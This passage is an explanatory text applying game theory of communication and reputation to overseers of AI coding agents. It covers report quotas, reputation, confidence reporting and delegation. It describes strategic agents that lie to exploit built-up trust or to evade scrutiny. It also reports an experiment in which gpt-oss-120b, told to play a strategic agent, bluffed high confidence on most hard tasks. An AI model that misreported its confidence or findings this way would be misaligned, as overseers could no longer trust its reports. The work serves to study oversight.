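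An agent that cares only about the action, and not about the state, creates a different problem. Under a quota it doesn't care which changes it flags, but if it is at all impatient, it will call the first 70 changes sound and flag the last 30, whatever their quality. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, solve this by having the overseer track the agent's total payoff, with later merges discounted. In communication phases the overseer follows the reports. In adjustment phases it ignores them and merges or rejects changes until the total is back at a fixed target. Since no report can alter that total, the agent has no reason to lie. With enough patience, the overseer makes perfectly informed decisions in almost every round. But the agent has no reason to be honest either, and Margaria and Smolin point out that if its payoff depends even slightly on the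 state, its best response can be far from the truth.

In both of these models, the agent sees what the overseer does. *Goodwill in communication* (Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) removes this feedback too, so the overseer never learns how good the advice was and the agent never learns whether the overseer followed it. The paper finds that an ongoing relationship still often helps, but can never fully replace the power to commit to a reporting rule in advance. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a similar setting and concludes that repetition can fully replace that power if the agent cares only about what the overseer does.

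In an example from Jain, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker adopts the second reform, 1 for the first and 0 for neither. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be good. With a single report, the think tank can get at most 1. If it could commit in advance to a rule for its recommendations, it would recommend the second reform whenever that one is good and a third of the time when it isn't, for an average payoff of 5/3. Jain proves that a quota under which two thirds of the recommendations are for the second reform sustains this average in the repeated game. By Jain's account, repetition doesn't improve the think tank's payoff in the equilibria that Kuvalekar and colleagues study.

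The two results use different notions of equilibrium. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each party to choose its best action after every possible history. An agent that can't see the overseer's actions can't base later reports on them, so the overseer should always do whatever seems best at the moment. Suppose the agent has used up its "sound" labels and reports one more sound change. If the overseer believes the report, it prefers to merge the change, and an agent that expects this is no longer bound by the quota. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which allows departures from the best choice as long as neither party could gain more than a tiny amount on average over the long run by deviating. Quotas bind in only a small fraction of rounds, near the end of each long block, so enforcing them barely lowers the overseer's average payoff per round.

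Which result applies to a real company depends on who carries out the rule. A program that counts labels and assigns reviews mechanically comes close to the behaviour Jain assumes. A reviewer who decides case by case is closer to the other model, and will probably make exceptions. An exact quota also makes exceptions more likely, because after the thirtieth flag the overseer has to merge a change that the agent has just called faulty. Capping only the "sound" reports avoids this. An agent that wants everything merged will use all 70 anyway, so the cap affects it in the same way as the quota. To enforce the cap, the overseer only has to reject or review a few changes that may have been fine.

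The overseer should also care who chooses the frequencies. In the think-tank example, if the quota requires the think tank to recommend each reform half the time, full honesty is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the think tank's expected payoff is 3/2 and the lawmaker always adopts the right reform. Under the quota the think tank prefers, a quarter of its recommendations for the second reform are wrong.

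### Unknown frequencies and short records

All of this assumes that the overseer knows how often each state occurs. If the quota is 30 flags per 100 changes but 40 are faulty, about ten faulty changes per 100 pass as sound, and a longer record doesn't reduce that share. The overseer can't estimate the true rate from the reports, because the quota determines how many flags they contain, so it needs an outside source, such as a random audit. Auditing 100 changes would give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so even a moderately good quota requires some checking.

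Drift is harder to deal with, because a quota hides it. If the agent's work gets worse, so that safety is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, an agent that matches its reports to the old frequencies inflates each number by 25%. The overseer loses about 0.013 per change, as much as with the four-cell reports from an agent with b = 0.04, and the reports look exactly like last quarter's. The quota also stays the same when the work improves, so an agent that writes the changes it rates still has to flag 30 of them and has less reason to write better ones.

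An overseer who is unsure how often each level should appear may prefer a looser test that tolerates ordinary variation and reacts only to clear distortions. The number of reports this test needs depends on how many levels the scale has. Suppose all levels are equally common, and the agent reports the riskiest level half as often as it should. The table gives the number of reports at which the expected shortfall reaches two standard deviations of chance variation.

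| Levels on the scale | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 144 |
| 100 | 1,584 |

The overseer can detect some distortions sooner. If the agent adds 0.04 to every number, the overseer can tell from the average rating after about 220 reports, however fine the scale. But an agent can keep the average correct by overrating its worst changes and slightly underrating the rest, so the overseer also has to watch the individual levels. At 20 changes a day, 1,584 reports take about 80 working days, and the true frequencies may have shifted by then.

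## How does doubt about the agent's aims change what it reports?

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows the agent's bias. With a real AI system, the overseer usually has only a guess and revises it as reports and outcomes come in. This belief is the agent's reputation. Each report now affects both the current decision and how much the overseer trusts later reports.

### Saving credibility for a large lie

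The friend-or-enemy model mentioned earlier comes from *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985). A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy tells the truth only until it can gain enough by lying.

For example, suppose that whatever the enemy gains, the overseer loses, and that the overseer stops listening after the first exposed lie. On a change with stakes of 1, the enemy loses 1 if the overseer follows an accurate report and gains 1 if the overseer believes a lie. If 20 such changes come before one with stakes of 50, the enemy does best to report the first 20 accurately, losing 20, and then lie to gain 50. Lying at once would gain it only 1. If all the changes had equal stakes, the enemy would do better to lie at once.

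After the 20 small changes, a friend and an enemy both have clean records, so the record doesn't help the overseer tell them apart. A clean record raises trust only if some enemies would have lied sooner. For example, if there are 50 friends and 50 enemies, and 25 of the enemies lie early, friends make up two thirds of the agents whose records are still clean. The overseer therefore learns about an agent's aims from small changes only when some enemies would find them worth lying about.

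In this version, one exposed lie ends the relationship. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992) analysed a version in which the adviser's own information is sometimes wrong, so a false report may be an honest mistake. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises their result as showing that an opposed adviser sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

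Suppose the agent's tests are right 90 percent of the time, and the overseer is 80 percent sure that the agent is honest. A dishonest agent reverses one report in five, so 26 percent of its reports are wrong instead of 10 percent. After one wrong report, the overseer's belief that the agent is honest falls from 80 to 61 percent, and five correct reports in a row restore it. A dishonest agent can therefore mislead the overseer repeatedly, but not at this rate forever, because an overseer who knows how often dishonest agents lie would typically be only 50 percent sure of its honesty after about 13 reports.

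### Why an aligned agent may withhold a true report

Sobel, Bénabou and Laroque assumed that a good adviser tells the truth. Morris dropped this assumption and found that an adviser who wants exactly what the overseer wants may lie to avoid looking biased.

In his model, translated to code review, a change is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The agent runs a test that is right with a known probability, here 90 percent, and reports "sound" or "faulty". The overseer chooses an action between 0 and 1, and its best choice equals the probability that the change is sound. The overseer then learns the truth, updates its belief about whether the agent is aligned or biased, and they play a second round with a new change. An aligned agent has the overseer's preferences, while a biased one always wants the highest action.

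Suppose the overseer is 80 percent sure that the agent is aligned. The overseer expects an aligned agent to report its test result and a biased one to say "sound" every time. An aligned agent calls 90 percent of sound changes "sound", so when the agent says "sound" and is correct, the overseer's probability that it is aligned falls to 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1), or about 78 percent.

| Report | Truth | Belief that the agent is aligned (80% before) |
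|---|---|---|
| "sound" | sound | 78% |
| "sound" | faulty | 29% |
| "faulty" | either | 100% |

Calling the change "sound" hurts the agent's reputation even when that is true, because biased agents say it more often, and calling it "faulty" helps even when that is false. Morris proves that these effects have the same direction in every informative equilibrium of the first round.

An aligned agent whose test shows a sound change must therefore choose between informing the overseer and protecting its reputation. If it says "sound", the overseer chooses an action of 0.77 and the average squared loss is 0.11. If it says "faulty", the action is 0.10 and the loss is 0.73, but the agent gains a perfect reputation, which lowers the expected loss in the second round from 0.105 to 0.090. Lying so reduces the total weighted loss only if the second round matters at least about 42 times as much as the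 first. That threshold is high if both rounds are ordinary changes, but not if the second round stands for a major release or a year of later decisions.

The agent in this model wants a good reputation only so that the overseer will listen to its accurate advice later. Morris shows that when this concern is strong enough, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the reports don't depend on the changes at all. As aligned agents call more sound changes faulty, a report of "sound" makes the overseer more suspicious. Biased agents then also have less reason to report "sound", until the overseer learns nothing from the reports. This can happen even when the agent is probably aligned.

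*Good Lies* (2019) describes the same pressure on political advisers. Because biased experts recommend tax breaks for an industry, an unbiased expert may avoid recommending one that would help the economy.

Overseers may still benefit from considering an agent's reputation. Morris separates three effects of learning about an adviser from its first-round advice: a biased adviser gives less biased advice, the decision maker learns more about whom to trust, and a good adviser becomes less sincere. Any of these effects can be the largest. If the third is, the overseer would gain by promising not to judge the agent on its early reports, provided it could keep the promise.

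### When the agent wants to look able

An agent may also care about appearing competent, perhaps because companies keep the agents that seem to know most. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) studies an expert that cares only about this. The expert receives evidence of varying strength and makes a report. An evaluator then learns the truth and judges the expert's ability. In the paper's main model, the expert uses at most two messages in equilibrium, however many are available, so it can convey which way its evidence points but not how strongly.

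A simplified case with three labels shows why. Suppose a change is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the agent's confidence in the more likely answer is uniformly distributed between 50 and 75 percent. Able and less able agents are equally confident on average, but the able ones are right more often. The agent can say "sound", "faulty" or "can't tell", and saying "can't tell" leaves its reputation unchanged.

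Suppose agents say "sound" when they are at least 60 percent sure of it. Those claims are right 67.5 percent of the time on average, and the evaluator judges them against that figure. An agent that is only 60 percent sure expects to fall short of it and lose reputation, so it says "can't tell" instead. The average accuracy of "sound" claims then rises, and the next least confident agents switch too. This continues until nobody says "sound", and the same happens to "faulty". If "sound" and "faulty" are the only labels in use, a hesitant agent picks the likelier one.

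In the one-number model, a smaller bias allowed more cells. Here the agent can convey at most two levels even though it has no stake in the decision, so the coarseness has a different cause. Valsecchi notes, from the 2006 version of the paper, that when one outcome is likely enough in advance, even the two-level report fails and only babbling, or uninformative reporting, survives. If nearly all changes are sound, an agent whose test finds a fault may still say "sound", because the test is probably wrong and a false alarm would make the agent look incompetent. Judging several experts against each other doesn't help either if their errors are independent.

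An agent that estimates the same thing repeatedly has another reason to distort its reports. Valsecchi describes a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole in which a manager keeps adjusting an investment as new information arrives. The manager at first overreacts to news in order to appear talented, but later underreacts because a large correction would suggest that the earlier judgements were poor.

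### How patient agents mix honesty and lies

An overseer may be as unsure about an agent's aversion to lying as about its goals. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient agent that faces a new overseer in each round. Every overseer sees all past recommendations and how each one turned out. The agent gains 1 whenever its change merges and loses c whenever its recommendation is false. Only the agent knows c, its lying cost. Every possible value of c is below 1, so every type of agent would lie to an overseer who believed it.

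Suppose 30 percent of changes are fit to merge, and an overseer merges only those that are at least 50 percent likely to be fit. If the overseers knew c, the agent's average payoff could not exceed 0.30, however patient it was. Doubt about c raises this limit. For an agent that doesn't mind lying, Pei's formula gives a highest payoff of about 0.49 if the overseers think c might be as high as 0.5, and 0.58 if they think it might be 0.9. The agent could get 0.60 if it could commit in advance to a random rule like the seller's in the earlier example. That rule would leave the overseers no better off than if they rejected everything.

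The agent gets these payoffs by imitating the type that most dislikes lying. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, all types lie some of the time while overseers are learning about the agent, and the most reluctant type lies least. Because even that type sometimes lies, one lie doesn't ruin the agent's reputation, and the agent can rebuild it before exploiting it again. The other types lie with certainty exactly when the overseers are almost sure the agent is the most reluctant type, so an excellent record doesn't justify less scrutiny in such an equilibrium.

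Pei also proves that in the equilibria best for the agent, no type of agent randomises between honesty and lying after every history of play. An overseer who assumes the agent lies at a constant rate would therefore misread it.

The journal version, *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023), presents the result as a proof of concept because it covers a special class of games. These payoffs are also the best the agent can get, and other equilibria of the same game are worse for it. When agents can send only recommendations, the possibility of a very honest type can even hurt dishonest types. If overseers think the agent might be one that never lies, moderately honest types gain by imitating that type. They then lie less often, so dishonest types have fewer chances to lie without standing out.

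### The Confidence Game

Overseers of AI systems often doubt the agent's honesty and its ability at the same time. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this with a confidence report that has only two levels. Each of two rounds works as follows, with the numbers from their experiment:

1. The agent learns whether its task is easy, with an 85 percent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 percent chance.
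2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The overseer either delegates the task for a fee of 0.10 or does it without help, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50. A completed task is worth 1.
4. The overseer sees whether the agent would have succeeded only if it delegated.

Delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60 percent, so a fully informed overseer would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. An able agent gets an easy task 80 percent of the time, and a less able agent gets one 20 percent of the time. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent maximises its fees, which it collects whether or not it succeeds.

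Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the overseer expected even strategic agents to be honest, it would believe that every "high" report came from an easy task. Easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time, so the overseer would put any failure after a "high" report down to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report "high", collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation.

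Here the overseer sees whether the task succeeded but never the probability the agent had in mind, and either kind of task can succeed or fail. In the audits discussed earlier, by contrast, a check revealed the true state, so a single comparison exposed a lie.

In the last round, every strategic agent whose report matters claims high confidence. If the overseer thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not, a "high" report then means a 62 percent chance of success instead of 85, which is just enough for the overseer to delegate. If the overseer thought the agent was only 40 percent likely to be honest, the chance would be 59 percent and the overseer would refuse.

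In the first round, a strategic agent must also consider how a bluff would affect the second. Arghal and colleagues divide the beliefs at which the overseer would delegate into three regions, based on how a result changes the agent's reputation when every strategic agent always claims high confidence. The table gives an example from each region, calculated with Bayes' rule from the experiment's numbers. Each pair lists the belief that the agent is honest, then the belief that it is able.

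| Region | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 90%, 90% | 89%, 97%: delegates again | 75%, 93%: delegates again |
| Fragile | 50%, 50% | 46%, 75%: delegates again | 13%, 36%: refuses |
| Exposed | 85%, 2.5% | 78%, 9%: refuses | 21%, 3%: refuses |

A success after a claim of high confidence can make the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because bluffers make such claims more often. In the exposed region, the agent is probably not able and seldom gets an easy task, so the claim is evidence of a bluff, and even a success doesn't outweigh that evidence.

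If the overseer delegates only after a "high" report, a strategic agent with a hard task reasons as follows:

- In the robust region it always bluffs, because it will keep the overseer's trust either way.
- In the fragile region a bluff fails 85 percent of the time and then costs the agent the next fee. It always bluffs if the present fee is worth more to it than 85 percent of the next one.
- In the exposed region a bluff always costs it the next fee, so it always bluffs if the present fee is worth more.

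An agent with a discount factor below 1 values the present fee more, so it bluffs on every hard task in all three regions. It bluffs less only if the second round counts for more than the first, as it might if that round represented many later tasks. Even then it can't stop bluffing altogether, because if it did, the overseer would again attribute failures to bad luck. The overseer's beliefs determine the share of hard tasks on which the agent bluffs, and making the agent even more patient doesn't reduce that share.

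An agent can also gain by claiming low confidence on an easy task, but only in equilibria where the overseer thinks honest agents are a minority. Honest agents report "high" on easy tasks, so an overseer would read a "low" report as the better sign only if it thought strategic agents outnumbered honest ones.

### What one language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. They told it the exact chance of success on each task, so poor calibration could not explain any false reports. They varied the overseer's beliefs and the weight on the first round, collecting about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations.

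The model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and on 56 percent of the hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 combinations. But in the robust region, where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, its rates were only 55 to 75 percent. The payoffs it said it expected suggest why. When an overseer was certain to delegate after a "high" report, the model put the chance at only 68 percent on average. It also behaved as though one failure could lose it the overseer's trust, even where this was impossible.

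The prompt described the model as a strategic agent that should maximise its payoff and whose report need not match the truth. The 56 percent therefore measures how the model plays an assigned role, not how often it would overstate its confidence in ordinary work. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the model didn't have to work out the payoffs from each report first, it bluffed on 62 to 86 percent of hard tasks.

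In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. It answered each question once in the ordinary way and once inside the game, giving 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between them | 0.096 | 0.192 |
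| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled in the game, but more than half of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the game made the answers worse. The last row is stronger evidence that information was lost, because stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well in the game. When the model stated a confidence of 0.90 or more, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent inside it.

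### How much the false reports cost

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much an overseer would lose from the bluffing measured in the first experiment. They compared this loss with the gains from delegation, which are the overseer's payoff with a perfectly honest agent minus its payoff with no agent. An overseer who takes the reports at face value loses 68 percent of those gains.

An overseer who knows exactly how the agent reports can avoid some of this loss, for instance by refusing to delegate to an agent with a poor reputation. But 71 percent of the loss remains, because easy and hard tasks now often produce the same report. This overseer still loses about 48 percent of the gains. The unavoidable share of the loss is largest when trust is high, and is 95 percent when the overseer starts out 90 percent sure that the agent is honest.

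Knowing how agents report can hurt an overseer that misjudges how many of them are able. When all agents are strategic and more than about 73 percent are able, an overseer that knows how they report but is too suspicious does worse than a naive one, because it turns away agents worth using.

These losses were calculated from formulas, with a simulated overseer that updates its beliefs perfectly but never delegates just to learn about the agent. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second. For less able agents, they reused the reports of a model that had been told it was able. When the model was told instead that it was less able, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often, so the calculation probably overstates the loss somewhat. All the measurements come from a single language model.

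### Why two levels do not make a report honest

The confidence report in this game has only two levels, the fewest an informative report can have, yet strategic agents still misuse it. In the one-number model, coarse categories could be credible because exaggerating led to a larger action than a mildly biased agent wanted. But an agent paid a fee for every delegated task wants delegation whether the task is easy or hard, so it gains by reporting "high" wherever the overseer draws the line between "low" and "high".

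A finer scale would not remove this incentive, since the overseer's decision is still yes or no and the agent would give whichever number secured the task. In the mathematics experiment, the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1 to three decimals. When asked plainly, it gave a multiple of 0.1 only 10 percent of the time. In the game, it did so 94 percent of the time, and 56 percent of its reports were exactly 1.0. The model limited itself to a few values without being asked to, and those values were less informative than the answers it gave when asked plainly.

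A longer record could do more for honesty than a different number of rating levels. In the game, tasks that an honest agent rates "high" succeed 85 percent of the time, whether or not the agent is able. When an able agent always bluffs, the tasks it rates "high" succeed 71 percent of the time. The expected shortfall reaches two standard deviations of chance variation after about 26 delegated tasks, or about 70 if the agent bluffs on 56 percent of its hard tasks, as the tested model did, but the game lasts only two rounds. The overseer also needs "high" to stand for a stated success rate, because a report that just said "confident" would give no rate to compare with the results.

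## When is the overseer better off with less detail?

So far the limits on detail have come from the agent, which has no reason to give more. An overseer may also gain by asking for less than it could get. Reading takes time, and an overseer that knows more may keep fewer of its promises. An agent that knows the overseer is watching may behave worse. Sometimes the overseer does best by asking for no report and letting the agent decide.

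### Paying for attention

Suppose the overseer loses 0.001 for each level that a report distinguishes, because it has to learn what the level means and keep a separate review routine for it. The figure is made up, on a scale where a loss of 1 means treating the most dangerous change as perfectly safe. Adding this loss for every level to the losses from the partition formula gives these totals.

| Cells | Honest agent, equal cells | b = 0.01 | b = 0.04 |
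|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0229 | 0.0244 |
| 3 | 0.0123 | 0.0125 | 0.0165 |
| 4 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 | 0.0172 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.0091 | not credible |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 0.0095 | not credible |
| 7 | 0.0087 | 0.0103 | not credible |

With b = 0.04, the agent could credibly distinguish four levels, but the overseer does better with three. With b = 0.01, the overseer does better with five levels than with the seven it could get. At the same penalty per level, even an honest agent should use only five or six levels. Ten would be worth having only if the penalty were less than about 0.0002 per level.

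When reading takes effort, the last credible cell is usually the first that stops being worth reading. At b = 0.04, the fourth cell adds so little that a reading cost of about 0.0003 per cell cancels its benefit. The overseer would prefer no report only if that cost reached about 0.06 per cell.

If reports can have only a few levels, the overseer also has to decide which states each level covers. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2024) studies this problem when the number of levels is fixed in advance and the sender is bound to report honestly. Levels should cover narrower ranges where states are common and where small differences matter a lot to the decision. For example, suppose changes are placed on a scale from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and the value of telling nearby states apart falls in a straight line from its highest point at 0 to zero at 1. By the paper's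 formula, the best single cut moves from 0.50 to about 0.42, so the level covering the more dangerous changes becomes narrower.

Human attention is scarce where AI agents do most of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the companies' voluntary reports to estimate that OpenAI escalated 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

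Studies of pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review, have more mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans, but pull requests from all five merged faster on average. So reviewers seem to spend more effort on some AI-written changes and none on others.

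It is harder to tell whether more detailed descriptions help. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that five coding agents wrote very different descriptions, from dense accounts of the code to polite, carefully structured ones, and that reviewers responded differently to each agent. GitHub Copilot's pull requests got the most comments and had the lowest merge rate. But the agents may also have worked on different tasks and written code of different quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description. None of these figures measures the downside of an additional rating level.

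A shortage of human attention is mainly a reason for a short summary rather than a less detailed report, because software can read a detailed report and show a person three levels. It can even be a reason to make the full report more detailed. An overseer that can read only 50 of 100,000 cases has to pick out the worst 0.05 percent, but the most alarming label that an agent with b = 0.04 can credibly use covers 1 percent, or 1,000 cases.

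### When detail tempts the overseer

Detailed reports can make it harder for an overseer to keep a promise to treat the agent's changes more leniently than it would like. *Relational communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2021) analyses this problem in a lasting relationship where the two parties can voluntarily pay each other. The state is new each round, and only the agent ever sees it.

Payments can be set so that the agent reports honestly. In the one-number model, the agent pays 2b times the safety it claims. With b = 0.04, claiming s = 0.60 costs 0.048, and each further 0.01 of claimed safety costs 0.0008. At the true value, this cancels the agent's gain from a slightly higher action, so it reports s exactly. This works even if neither party cares about the future. The money isn't wasted, because the overseer can return the average payment before each round.

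The two parties together do best with a compromise between their ideal actions, but once the overseer knows the state s, it would rather choose its own ideal. The value of the future relationship limits how far from that ideal the overseer can be trusted to go. Kolotilin and Li call a state "high conflict" if the compromise lies beyond this limit.

Suppose the agent wants an action of 0.8 + 0.2s, which makes it far more lenient than the overseer about dangerous changes, though the two agree about perfectly safe ones. Suppose also that the agent's losses count three times as much in money as the overseer's. The best compromise is then 0.6 + 0.4s. If the overseer can be trusted to go at most 0.3 above its own ideal, it will keep to the compromise when s is at least 0.5. For the most dangerous change, the compromise is 0.6, but the overseer will go no higher than 0.3.

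If the agent instead gives every change below some cutoff the same label, the overseer acts on their average safety, so its response no longer drops as steeply for the worst changes. With a uniform prior, the best cutoff under Kolotilin and Li's condition is about 0.80. The overseer then expects a safety of 0.40 for changes below the cutoff and chooses an action of 0.70. Including the changes between 0.5 and 0.80, for which the overseer would have kept its promise anyway, raises the average and brings the action for the whole group closer to the compromise.

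The merged report raises the parties' combined payoff but makes the overseer's decisions worse. The overseer's average squared error is 0.060 with full detail and 0.115 with the merged report, which is worse than the 0.083 it would have with no information. The overseer is better off only if the agent pays it enough to compensate for the worse decisions. An AI agent usually has nothing to pay with, and even if it did, a company may not want to accept payment for leniency on dangerous code.

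The conditions are also narrow. In the version with squared losses, merging helps only if some states are high conflict and the overseer's ideal action responds to the state more than twice as strongly as the compromise does. The second condition can't hold if the overseer's losses count for at least half of the total and both parties want a higher action for safer changes. It also can't hold if the agent's bias is constant. For example, if the agent always wants 0.04 more and both parties' losses count equally, the compromise is always 0.02 above the overseer's ideal. The overseer is equally tempted to withhold that 0.02 for every change, so hiding the state doesn't reduce the temptation. Kolotilin and Li also find that the best reports become more detailed as the parties become more patient.

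They similarly find that information the overseer gets without the agent's help, such as from an independent test dashboard, generally lowers what the two parties can achieve together. An overseer with a dashboard loses less if the agent stops advising it, so it has less reason to keep its promises, and the agent can no longer hide differences that the dashboard shows. But this is little reason for an overseer to give up the dashboard if it receives no payments and cares only about its own decisions.

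### Agents that know what the overseer sees

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between observing an agent's action and observing its outcome. The agent in the model makes the decision itself and cares only about appearing competent.

In his example, put in terms of code review, half the changes are faulty and half the agents are able. An able agent's test always catches a faulty change but gives a random result on a sound one. A less able agent's test gives a random result on both kinds of change. The agent doesn't know how able it is. It sees one test result and either blocks the change or merges it, and the overseer later learns whether the change was faulty.

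If the overseer expects agents to follow their tests and sees each decision, it forms these beliefs about the chance that the agent is able:

| Decision | Change was faulty | Change was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 67% | 50% |
| Merge | 0% | 50% |

Blocking never makes an agent look worse than merging does, and sometimes makes it look much better, so an agent blocks the change even when its test indicates that the change is sound. The overseer can't sustain its original beliefs given this behavior, and agents eventually make the same decision every time, whatever their tests show. They are right half the time, and the overseer learns nothing about which agents are able.

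Now suppose the overseer sees only whether the decision was right. A right decision raises its belief that the agent is able to 60 percent, and a wrong one lowers it to 33 percent. The agent looks more able when it is right, so it follows its test and is right five eighths of the time. The overseer gets better decisions and also learns something about the agent's ability.

The benefit of less detail depends on ability showing up mainly in one kind of case. If able agents wrongly blocked at most a quarter of sound changes instead of half, agents would follow their tests even when the overseer saw every decision. Seeing the decisions would then help the overseer recognise able agents without doing any harm. This problem is most likely with agents whose skill the overseer associates with one answer, such as a security reviewer that earns its reputation by finding flaws.

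An overseer that would gain from not looking at the agent's decisions also has trouble holding back. Once the agent has decided, looking can only help the overseer judge it, so the overseer has to commit in advance to not looking. Prat also finds that the more often the overseer learns the results, the more of the decisions it can observe without causing conformity. When the overseer rarely learns the results, an agent that imitates an able one is unlikely to get caught.

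Prat suggests that the pattern may help explain a 1992 finding by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. They reported that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched the pension funds more closely and asked their managers to explain their strategies. The finding is consistent with the model but doesn't test it, since the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

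Two of Prat's assumptions matter a great deal for AI agents. The first is that the overseer can't tie the agent's reward to results, whereas a developer that trains an agent often can. Prat cites a 1979 result by Bengt Holmström that more information about the agent never hurts when payment can depend on what the overseer observes. The second assumption is that the overseer learns about a decision too late to change it. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of seeing what an agent is about to do in code review, which is being able to stop it.

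A principal may also find it harder to commit to threats when it can easily get information about an agent's performance, as *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows. Suppose a company says it will replace any agent whose change causes an outage. If it can't find out why the outage happened, replacing the agent makes sense, because agents with outages are worse on average. If it can easily investigate and finds that an excellent agent skipped a test, it will want to keep that agent. An agent that knows it is excellent then has less reason to run the test.

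Kivinen and Kuzmics raised a similar objection to permanent distrust, but there the overseer was tempted to forgive because future reports were valuable. In Crémer's model, the temptation comes from having good information, so the overseer can reduce it by staying ignorant. Crémer's later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), shows that restricting the flow of information can also give an agent more reason to reveal what it knows. However, a company that never investigates outages also keeps fewer of its good agents and learns less about preventing the next one.

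### Letting the agent decide

If the overseer delegates, it loses b² on every change, because the agent chooses s + b. For b = 0.04 that is 0.0016, about an eighth of the 0.0132 it loses with the best unchecked report. The overseer may never learn s, but the action still reflects everything the agent knows.

A cap on the agent's choice improves on this slightly. If the cap is c, the agent chooses s + b until it reaches c and then stays there. Raising the cap a little changes the action only for changes with s above c − b. The overseer gains if their average safety is above c and loses if it is below. That average is (c − b + 1)/2, and setting it equal to c gives

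c = 1 − b.

The cap affects changes with s above 1 − 2b. Each of the others still produces a loss of b², and the losses add up to b² − 4b³/3. With b = 0.04, the cap is 0.96 and the loss is 0.0015. The agent decides how much review each change gets, but the cap ensures that even the safest 8 percent get a light check.

| Bias | Best unchecked report | Agent decides | Agent decides up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
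| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

In this model, delegation is better for the overseer than any informative one-shot report. A report with at least two cells gives the overseer a loss of at least b² from the cells' unequal sizes, plus a further loss from their width. Delegation without a cap gives a loss of b², so it is worse than ignoring the agent when b² exceeds 1/12 (a bias above about 0.29). With the cap, delegation is better than ignoring the agent for any bias below 1/2, and over that range its loss is b(1 − 2b)²/3 lower than that of the best mediated report.

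Holmström (1977, 1984) studied how to set limits on a delegated decision. Melumad and Shibano later compared all possible sets of permitted actions and found that the best one is an interval. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended the analysis and showed that an interval remains best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compared delegation with reporting and found that a principal prefers delegation unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

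Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off. The overseer can work out s from the agent's choice and would like to correct for the agent's bias. An agent that expects this will distort its choices, as it would a report.

Delegation therefore works only if the overseer can leave the agent's choices alone. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) ask when repeated interaction makes a promise to do so credible. They find that when the bias is small, letting the agent choose anything below a threshold is best under any smooth distribution of states. In the running example, overruling the agent once gains the overseer at most 0.0016. If the agent then goes back to four-cell reports, the overseer loses an extra 0.0117 in every later round. The overseer will therefore not overrule the agent if its discount factor is at least about 0.12.

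Dessein also noted that an intermediary can help when the bias is too large for plain delegation. Suppose the better-informed agent has a bias of b = 0.30, and the overseer gives the decision to a second agent with a bias of 0.15, which first hears a report from the better-informed one. The two agents' biases are close enough for a two-cell report. The overseer's loss is about 0.066, which is lower than if it delegated to the first agent or ignored it, but higher than under delegation with a cap.

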